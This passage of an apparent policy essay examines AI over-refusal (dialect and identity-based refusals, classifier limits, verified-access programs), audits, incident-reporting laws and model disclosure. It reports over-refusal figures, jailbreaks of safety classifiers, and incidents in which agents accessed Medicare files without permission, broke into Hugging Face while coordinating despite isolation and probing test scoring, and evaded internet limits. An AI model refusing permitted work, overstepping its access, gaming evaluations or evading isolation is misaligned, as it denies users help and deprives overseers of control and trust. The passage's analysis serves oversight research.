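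Outside evaluators had a similar problem with Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several couldn't test it fully because its classifiers blocked some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model. AI researchers, including safety experts, complained that some limits on questions about building advanced models were hidden from users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible. A hidden limit is worse than an open refusal because the user doesn't know to look for help elsewhere.

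None of these tests covers people who ask about abuse or sexuality. A teenager who wants to know whether what an uncle did was a crime may have to use words that also appear in requests for abusive material. Researchers could measure over-refusal here by asking counselors to write the questions that victims commonly bring to them, then recording how often current models refuse or answer evasively.

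### Refusals that depend on language or identity

Some users are also more likely to be refused because of the language they write in. In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) gave 27 AI systems one set of questions in standard Arabic and a different, larger set in Iraqi Arabic. Fable 5 refused seven of the Iraqi questions, and Anthropic's system labeled each one a cybersecurity risk. These seven questions asked for the meaning of everyday words, including those for "now", "good", "children" and "tea house". Six of them were among the 50 comprehension questions, a refusal rate of 12% for that group. The other 26 systems refused no questions.

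Fable 5 refused none of the questions in standard Arabic, but only 20 of those tested comprehension. If its true refusal rate on those 20 were also 12%, it would still have about an 8% chance of refusing none of them. Still, the word for "tea house" doesn't suggest a cyberattack, so unfamiliar dialect is a plausible explanation. Alseelawi and Aljumaily attribute the refusals to safety training that included too little of the dialect. They couldn't inspect that training, so a developer would have to test this by adding Iraqi examples to it and running the same questions again.

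Over-refusal sometimes disadvantages English speakers more than speakers of less common languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts were about race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the neutral prompts that contained the phrase "Black person".

Refusals also vary with how users describe themselves. In their dialect experiment, Haq and Saldías found more refusals for users who said they were Black. They also cite a study in which three older models withheld information more often when a short biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

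Dialect alone has a less consistent effect. Kondapally and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused to judge tweets in either African American or standard English. When Llama 3.1 8B compared the two side by side, it refused 11% of the time for both. After training meant to make it fairer, its refusal rate fell unevenly, to 5.46% for African American English prompts and 2.85% for standard English prompts.

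Refusals can also depend on whom a request is about. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), every model tested refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than requests about other religious groups, and refused requests about Taoists least often. This is a different kind of inequality, because the person asking could belong to any group.

These gaps are strictly a conflict only if the safeguard against catastrophe causes them. The Iraqi case comes closest, since the refusals came from a filter against cyberattacks. GPT-5.2's refusals about race probably stem more from training against offensive speech, which is a measure against present harm.

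### Partial answers and narrower filters

A developer can train a model to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing. OpenAI calls this safe completion and introduced it with GPT-5. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to answer requests it judges acceptable and decline the rest. Safe-completion training rewards helpful answers and penalizes unsafe content in proportion to the damage it could do. If a user asks about a dangerous virus, the model might explain how doctors diagnose and treat the infection but leave out laboratory methods.

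According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor o3 on dual-use requests and more helpful, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. These are the developer's own results. Partial answers also carry a risk, because someone could collect many harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous project.

Users strongly dislike flat refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that participants rated them below refusals that gave a reason, and rated both well below full answers. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a refusal was justified, and training a model mainly on them might weaken its safeguards.

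Narrower filters have the clearest measured benefit. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but didn't publish how many it misses compared with the old one. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so the change helped patients and students much more than professional biologists.

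Checking the conversation in stages can also reduce mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a lightweight check of the model's internal activations screens every exchange. A classifier that needs more compute then examines only the exchanges that look suspicious, reading the answer together with the question. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker got the system to answer all eight test questions about weapons in full detail. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from the earlier 0.38%, but this is an average over all users, so an expert chemist could still face a much higher rate.

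### Access for verified professionals

A developer can also check who the user is and relax the filter for people it trusts. This addresses the problem Campbell and colleagues found, since a model can't tell whether a student who claims to be defending a network is telling the truth. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and members in its highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the company was expanding the program in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic has a program that gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards.

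OpenAI's program accepts individuals, which makes it more open than one that requires an employer. These individuals still have to give up some privacy in a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device.

When only certain institutions can get access, people outside them lose out. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to approved organizations. A volunteer who maintains free software used by thousands of hospitals might need it as much as a bank's security team does, but has no organization to apply through. Access can also depend on nationality. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right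 away, so it suspended both models for everyone until the end of the month.

Institutional affiliation is also weak evidence of good intentions, as the chikungunya grant application from a military researcher shows. Reviewing the project, the laboratory's safety record and the applicant's past use would be a better test, although it takes more staff than checking an email address.

The membership numbers show demand but not how well the programs work. Developers could publish how many applicants they reject, by country and type of employer, and compare the refusals that members get before and after they join.

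### Whether the price is fair

Defenders of strict filters reply that preventing mass death justifies a small inconvenience, and the arithmetic often supports them. Suppose each wrongly blocked request in the earlier example delays someone by 15 minutes, for a total of 1,250 hours across 5,000 requests. If 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests would otherwise lead to an attack that kills 100,000 people, blocking 10 dangerous requests saves 100 lives on average, which is worth far more than the lost hours.

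If the chance is 1 in a billion, the filter saves a thousandth of a life on average. For a person with 40 years left to live, that equals about 350 hours, which is less than the time lost to the filter. The reply therefore depends on uplift, the help an attacker gets from the model beyond what he could find elsewhere.

Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company is judging its own product, and earlier studies of how much models help people plan attacks had mixed results. But newer models contain more biological knowledge, and a developer can't wait for an attack to find out whether its estimate was right. A company may also fear lawsuits, which gives it a reason to refuse requests even when its model would provide little extra help.

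Blocking one model's answers does less good when other models will answer. In Weidener and colleagues' test, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only 1 of 75 attempts at openly harmful requests. A filter on a stronger model is still useful if that model would give better help than these three, which is most likely for the newest models and the hardest steps of a project.

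Fable 5 also provides an example of apparently small uplift. Researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same ones. Anthropic still added a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Export controls were keeping the model off the market at the time, so Anthropic had a strong reason to add the classifier whether or not it prevented any attacks.

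The reply is also a better justification for having a filter than for having a broad one. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign protein requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use requests were already at 100%, so the extra refusals gained nothing on this benchmark. They may have made the safeguards harder to defeat, which the benchmark didn't measure. Anthropic could test this by having the same team attack the same model with the broad filter and with a narrow one. It could then compare how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate requests each filter blocks for doctors, biologists and speakers of different dialects.

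## Independent audits and incident reporting

Anthropic itself measured how much its narrower biology filter helped, and outsiders can't easily check the result. An independent audit lets an outsider check results like this by examining an AI system, or the company behind it, against a set of criteria and reporting the findings to the company, a regulator or the public. In incident reporting, a company or a witness describes something that has gone wrong so that others can prevent similar incidents.

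Arnold and Toner proposed independent audits and incident reporting as common ground. In principle, an auditor can look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities, but the best-known laws requiring AI audits each cover only one kind of harm.

### Who does the auditing

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people with an interest in AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. It classifies audits as first-party when the company's own staff carry them out, second-party when contractors do, and third-party when the auditors have no contract with the company.

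Internal auditors usually have the best access. In the survey, 58% of contractors and 50% of auditors with no contract lacked data or technical details they needed, while no internal auditors did, though each group had 16 people or fewer. Internal audits can also change what a company does. In 2018, Amazon abandoned a hiring program after its own review found that it discriminated against women. But companies rarely publish such reviews. Journalists at ProPublica had no contract to lose when they reported that a program for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

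Auditors are less independent when the company they audit hires them. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid for a study of its own product, some of its employees co-wrote the paper, and the company then advertised the result as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to a long record in other industries of auditors compromised because the company they were auditing had chosen, paid or employed them.

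Economists have tested a remedy for this problem in audits of industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is good evidence that independent audits can reduce harm, at least where auditors measure something as definite as smoke and a regulator can punish violators.

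AI auditors often can't make companies act on their findings. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company didn't make, and 65% said companies wouldn't commit to fixing the problems an audit found. Only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools, so two auditors could examine the same system and disagree about whether it passed.

### What an auditor needs to see

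An auditor's conclusions also depend on their access to the AI system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the following levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own inputs | Sending a hiring program pairs of resumes that differ only in race |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | Finding out how close a model came to giving a dangerous answer |
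| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and activations, with permission to retrain it | Checking whether a little extra training brings back dangerous knowledge |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, computer code and the company's own test results | Tracing a bias to its source, or finding a test the company ran and didn't publish |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why auditors need more than a model's outputs. Auditors can try only a small fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, an outsider can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. If it was the filter, anyone who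 steals the weights can get the answer.

An auditor with full access to a model could leak its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on outputs. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any useful audit, because outputs show how a system behaves, whatever its internal design. It leaves open when auditors need more than that. An auditor can learn a lot about a hiring program from paired resumes. The case for deeper access seems stronger when the auditor is looking for a hidden objective, although the most successful tools in the largest test so far didn't read activations.

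Training data and company records could help address both present harms and catastrophic risks. The same document might show that a developer left out examples about disability and that it shortened a weapons test to meet a release date.

### New York's audits of hiring programs

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion programs audited every year for race and sex bias. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires auditors to calculate how often a program selects people from each group, then divide that rate by the most-selected group's rate to get an impact ratio.

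Suppose a program recommends interviews for 40 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but doesn't require it to stop using the program. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected applicant could cite the ratio in a complaint.

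The ratio doesn't cover disability or age, so it would miss the penalties against disabled and older candidates that researchers have found in language models. It also doesn't measure how well the program chooses employees.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that should tell applicants about the program. The law applies only if a program replaces human judgment, overrules it, or counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own program does. An employer with no published report may therefore be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may not use such a program at all. The study calls this "null compliance".

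Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The programs may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Fines for not publishing can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

The city hasn't put much pressure on them either. It relied on complaints, but few applicants can complain if they don't know that a program assessed them. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about these programs, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found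 at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and said it would ask employers for interviews and demonstrations where appropriate. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described gaps in enforcement.

*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it, or only made it harder to see. The city could find out more by inspecting a random sample of employers, including those that say the law doesn't cover them.

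### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers beginning in January 2028, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. California and New York also have laws on frontier models, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

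The details here come from the engrossed bill, a version that the Illinois General Assembly printed before the governor signed it. Each large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and an auditor checks every year whether the developer has followed the plan and met the law's other requirements. The auditor should notice if a company promised to test each new model for weapons knowledge and then skipped a test, but a company that promised only an easy test could pass both the test and the audit.

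The bill gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary", including documents the company has published only in redacted form. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is mostly outside-the-box access. The audit provisions don't expressly mention model weights or a right to run new tests. The company can also require auditors to work on its premises and can limit the notes they take.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. These rules are stricter than those many AI auditors have worked under. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a second-party audit by Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definition. An auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment suggests that audits would improve if the state assigned the auditors and paid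 them from a fund that developers finance.

The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audit does not cover discrimination or ordinary privacy loss, so a rejected job applicant in Illinois gains nothing from the new audit law. Illinois had separately drafted rules on employers' notices about AI, but it had postponed them as of June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. There is no sign that work on SB 315 caused the delay.

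### Registries and promises

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, and SB 813, which sets out how outside organizations can check AI systems against state law, according to CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, written before the legislature finished with the bill, describes it as banning conflicts of interest and having a state agency handle reports of misconduct.

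The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described an early version of the bill as setting minimum standards for audits under any state law. The registry could therefore enable audits under a future law on hiring programs as well as one on frontier models, though a registry alone doesn't require anyone to commission an audit.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On September 29, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that no court can enforce. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

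| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates by race and sex | Age, disability, and any duty to fix the program |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether a developer follows its plan for catastrophic risk | Discrimination, and any minimum standard for the plan's tests |
| California's AB 1405 | The auditors' independence and conduct | Any duty to commission an audit |
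| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Frontier development, from within the company | Any legal duty to keep them there |
| White House accord | The companies' own controls | Any legal penalty |

DLA Piper (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress have drafted a bill that would have the federal government license the auditors of large frontier developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

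### Learning from incidents

Supporters of incident reporting often point to aviation. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to a system run by NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes the names and looks for patterns. If several crews misread the same chart, the publisher can correct it before anyone crashes. The system also collects reports of near misses, which are much more common than accidents. Pilots have a reason to report their own errors because the aviation regulator usually won't penalize an honest mistake that was reported promptly.

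AI has nothing that complete. The table compares two public collections of incidents with three laws.

| System | What counts | Who reports, and when | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Anyone, at any time | Everyone |
| OECD's monitor | Harm to people, rights, property or the environment, and events that could have led to it | Software collects news articles | Everyone |
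| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk systems, within 15 days at most; developers of models with systemic risk, "without undue delay" | Regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths and injuries, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Frontier developers, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State officials, with an anonymous yearly summary for the public |
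| Illinois's SB 315 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State officials, with an anonymous yearly summary from 2029 |

The public collections cover both kinds of harm, but they depend on someone noticing. Reporters will write about a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but if a program rejects a woman because of her disability and she never learns that a program was involved, there will be no article for the collections to include.

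Of the three laws, the EU's defines incidents most broadly, and its definition can include discrimination. A regulator that receives a report about fundamental rights has to inform the public bodies that protect those rights, which would be a good way to get one report to people with different expertise. However, the EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, so nobody yet knows how well this will work.

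Like aviation's incident reporting systems, SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 keep reports confidential, but they cover very few near misses. Under the Illinois bill, a break-in that exposes a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if someone is hurt or killed. Deception by the model is the only trigger that doesn't require harm to have happened already. Both let members of the public report incidents, though an ordinary user is unlikely to know that a model has deceived its developer.

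Incident reports could help auditors decide what to test. For example, an auditor who learns that a hiring program has rejected several deaf applicants after video interviews could test how the program treats deaf applicants. But 42% of the auditors who answered a question from Costanza-Chock and colleagues lacked the access they needed to reports of harm after a system's release. In a slightly larger group, 35% either didn't know about such reporting or didn't include it in their audits. One internal auditor told the researchers that the company had a reporting system but people hardly used it.

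### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

This incident may have involved both kinds of harm. If the files held patients' records, it violated someone's privacy. An agent had also gained unauthorized access, and its developer didn't find out for weeks. A more capable agent could do much more damage in that time.

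SB 53 probably didn't require a report. No one is known to have died or been hurt, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. The law counts unauthorized access only when it is to the model's weights, so the agent's access to someone else's files didn't qualify. If the agent had deceived OpenAI by hiding its actions in a way that made catastrophe substantially more likely, the company would have had 15 days to tell California. It would have met that deadline only if it learned of the incident on or after August 26. It would have missed Illinois's 72-hour deadline if it learned of the incident on any date in August.

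Both reporting deadlines start when the company finds out about the incident, so neither covers the weeks between June and August. A company that monitors its agents badly gets more time before it has to report anything.

The EU's rules wouldn't normally apply to an Australian portal. If the agent had opened patients' records at a French insurer instead, the event could have counted as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which include data protection. OpenAI would then have had to report it without undue delay, even though nobody was injured.

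Australia's privacy law requires an organization to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm. That duty falls mainly on whoever holds the records, which here was the government. To notify patients, the government depended on learning of the breach from a company that may have had no duty to report it.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor could add the case as soon as it became public, but they have no power to force its disclosure.

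One report could serve both patients and safety researchers, but they need different facts. Patients want to know which files the agent opened and whether anyone copied them, while safety researchers want to know what task the agent was doing, why it went to the portal, and why nobody noticed. The Illinois bill requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, which wouldn't help either group much.

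### The Hugging Face investigations

A much larger incident shows what outsiders can learn when they get good access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI discovered four days later that its agents had probably caused it. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report alongside reports by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

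METR examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of them apart, but METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face couldn't have learned this from its own records, which could show that someone had broken in but not what the agents had communicated to each other. The findings also affect what a developer should fix, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents from trying to work out how they are scored, or to stop hundreds of agents from coordinating when their developer thinks they are isolated.

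The conclusion about motives is less certain than the count of messages. METR described its investigation as brief, and an agent's written reasoning can omit what influenced it, as the hiring experiments showed.

It is harder to say whether the investigations made anyone safer. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on August 18, before the reports were published, so their publication can't have caused that decision. On September 20, an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then paused much more of its work. The investigations may still have led to improvements that prevented something worse. To show this, OpenAI could publish which recommendations it adopted and how often its agents left their permitted area before and after each change.

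### Whether the same audit reduces both harms

The best evidence of an AI audit reducing a present harm comes from face-analysis programs. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) retested the programs from Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit and found that all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The audited companies might have improved anyway, but the contrast makes it likely that public criticism led them to improve sooner.

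Unlike many other audits, that one was independent, named the companies, and used a measurement that anyone could repeat. Local Law 144 has a simple measurement too, but most employers in the *Null Compliance* sample published nothing. SB 315 will require publication, but its auditors will judge whether a company complies with a plan, and a company can improve its paperwork without making its models safer.

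There is no comparable result for catastrophic risk, although auditors have caught planted saboteurs in tests. Researchers could count lesser events, such as when an agent leaves its permitted area, or when an audit finds a dangerous ability before release and the developer then removes it.

A single institution might still help with both, for instance by training auditors and protecting them from pressure. But someone who can tell whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus may know nothing about employment law. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents wanted several agencies to regulate audits, each in its own subject. The laws also cover different systems. SB 315 doesn't cover simple scoring programs, however many applicants they reject, and Local Law 144 doesn't cover a frontier model until an employer uses it. When an audit finds a fault, a developer can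 delay the release of a dangerous model, but an applicant whom a biased program has already rejected needs a new decision or compensation.

Illinois could test the synergy when its audits begin in 2028 by choosing half of the developers at random and adding a bias auditor to each of their audit teams, with the same access to records and the same power to publish. The shared access would have worked for both safety and bias auditing if the bias auditors found discrimination that ordinary testing had missed, the developers corrected it, and the safety auditors found at least as many problems as in the other half. Only a handful of companies are large enough to qualify, so the state would need several years of audits to learn much from the comparison.

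## Public disclosure against secrecy

An auditor can read a company's confidential records without making them public, but rejected job applicants, journalists and most researchers can use only what companies publish. Publication helps them find faults, though some of what a company knows about its models could also help an attacker. How much public scrutiny conflicts with security depends on which information the company discloses.

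| What a company could disclose | Who benefits | What danger it may create |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | People whose writing or records are in it, and researchers looking for bias | It can expose private details or point to dangerous material |
| Model weights | Researchers, and organisations that want to run the model themselves | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |
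| Test results | Customers, regulators and people a biased model might reject | A detailed weapons test could serve as instructions |
| Safety plans | Anyone checking whether the company keeps its promises | Attackers could learn where its defences are thin |
| Known weaknesses | Customers and other developers who can protect themselves | Criminals could exploit a weakness before the company fixes it |
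| Real-world use | Researchers studying how many people a fault affects | Readers might identify individual users |

### What secrecy can prevent

In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished hazardous data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from hazardous ideas, which can be dangerous without any details. A developer can often withhold the data and publish the finding. For example, it could report that a model helped novices complete six of ten laboratory steps, but not name the steps. An attacker would still learn which model to use, but a government would also learn that the model needs strong safeguards.

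Another reason to keep test questions secret is that questions a developer publishes may end up in the next model's training data, and a good score will then mean less. This applies to tests for bias as much as to tests for weapons knowledge.

The case for protecting model weights is even stronger. Someone who steals them gets the model without its separate filters and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer therefore has good reason not to publish detailed security plans, although it can disclose what kinds of protection it uses.

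A known weakness usually needs to be kept secret only temporarily. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the company privately, gives it time to release a fix, and then publishes. This also works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because every user gets the fix at once.

### What secrecy can hide

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence although he couldn't examine how a commercial program had calculated his risk of reoffending, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. ProPublica found racial differences in the same program's errors without the formula, but it needed records of the program's real-world use. Its reporters compared scores released by a Florida county with later arrests.

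Open data has exposed other present harms. Because the C4 dataset was public, Dodge and colleagues could measure how much African American English its word filter had removed. Olmo 3's developers published its safety examples, so Wang and colleagues could count how rarely disability came up in them. Outsiders cannot run these checks on most commercial models.

More disclosure isn't always better for the people affected. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence designed to keep control of the recordings with the communities that gave them. Publishing the recordings would help researchers, but the communities would lose that control.

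### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, of which 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use. Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the scores.

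The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

The fall in 2025 partly reflects a harder test. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged about 22, compared with about 49 for the nine they had scored before. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

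| Information | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 | Which harm it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 | Present: use of people's work |
| Size of the training data | 5 | Both, indirectly |
| Computation used in the final training run | 2 | Catastrophic: a rough sign of capability |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | Both: whether test scores mean anything |
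| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 | Both, depending on the risks tested |
| Evidence that safeguards work | 3 | Both, depending on the safeguard |
| Level of risk the company considers unacceptable | 7 | Mostly catastrophic |
| Protection against theft of the weights | 8 | Catastrophic |
| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 | Present: how many people a fault reaches |

Wan and colleagues also found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI didn't explain whether a user who asks for deletion will have their data removed from the training data. This omission is a present harm, and correcting it seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

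IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It doesn't show that a frontier developer could safely do the same, because IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build and is far less capable than a frontier model. But much of the list doesn't become more dangerous to disclose as a model improves. A company could report its licensed data sources or its energy use whether or not its model can answer virology questions.

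### Open weights

Model weights are the hardest case, because publishing them can reduce some present harms while making others worse, and a developer can't undo it.

Open weights have made much of the research on bias possible. Karvonen and Marks could remove racial and gender gaps from hiring decisions only in models whose activations they could edit. AuditBench's audits for hidden objectives also relied on an open-weight model. Open weights also let people run models on their own devices. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its patients' notes to an AI company.

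Developers can release a model's weights while disclosing little about how they built it. Among the open-weight developers that Wan and colleagues scored for transparency, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads such a model can study its behavior and internal workings but can't find out whose writing it was trained on.

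The best-documented misuse of open weights, making deepfakes of real people, is a present harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable versions of image models adapted to depict particular individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of these versions, 96% depicted women, and many carried labels showing that their makers intended them for sexual images. Adapting a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

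Closed models can cause the same harm. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real women on the social network X. After regulators protested, the company restricted the feature. Nobody can restrict a model in this way once thousands of people have downloaded it, although a website can stop distributing it.

The evidence on catastrophic misuse is less direct. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the dangers of openly releasing some future models might outweigh the benefits. They suggested that developers could get many of the same benefits through alternatives such as controlled access for researchers or a gradual release that could stop if problems appeared.

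Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that assessments should measure marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. Assessments should also account for existing defences. Instructions for making a virus are less useful, for instance, if laboratories that sell DNA screen every order. They found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured marginal risk, though the evidence was stronger for sexual images than for biological weapons.

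Both arguments are sound, but the balance has shifted since 2024, because developers now say that their strongest closed models could help someone make a weapon. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models are about four months behind closed ones on average. If the same gap applied to biology, the filters on a closed model would only delay the danger by a few months. But the estimate is of general ability, and an open model could match a closed one at programming while knowing much less about viruses. Developers could deliberately widen that gap in knowledge with the filtering method that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

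The choice therefore depends on the model. Keeping a cassava model secret would not prevent a catastrophe. An image model can hurt thousands of women without endangering humanity, so its developer should remove sexual images and pictures of children from the training data before release. The case against release is strong for a frontier model that gives real help with weapons, because a mistaken release cannot be undone and researchers can do much of their work through controlled access. A clinic would still lose the privacy of running the model on its own computers.

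### Redacted reports

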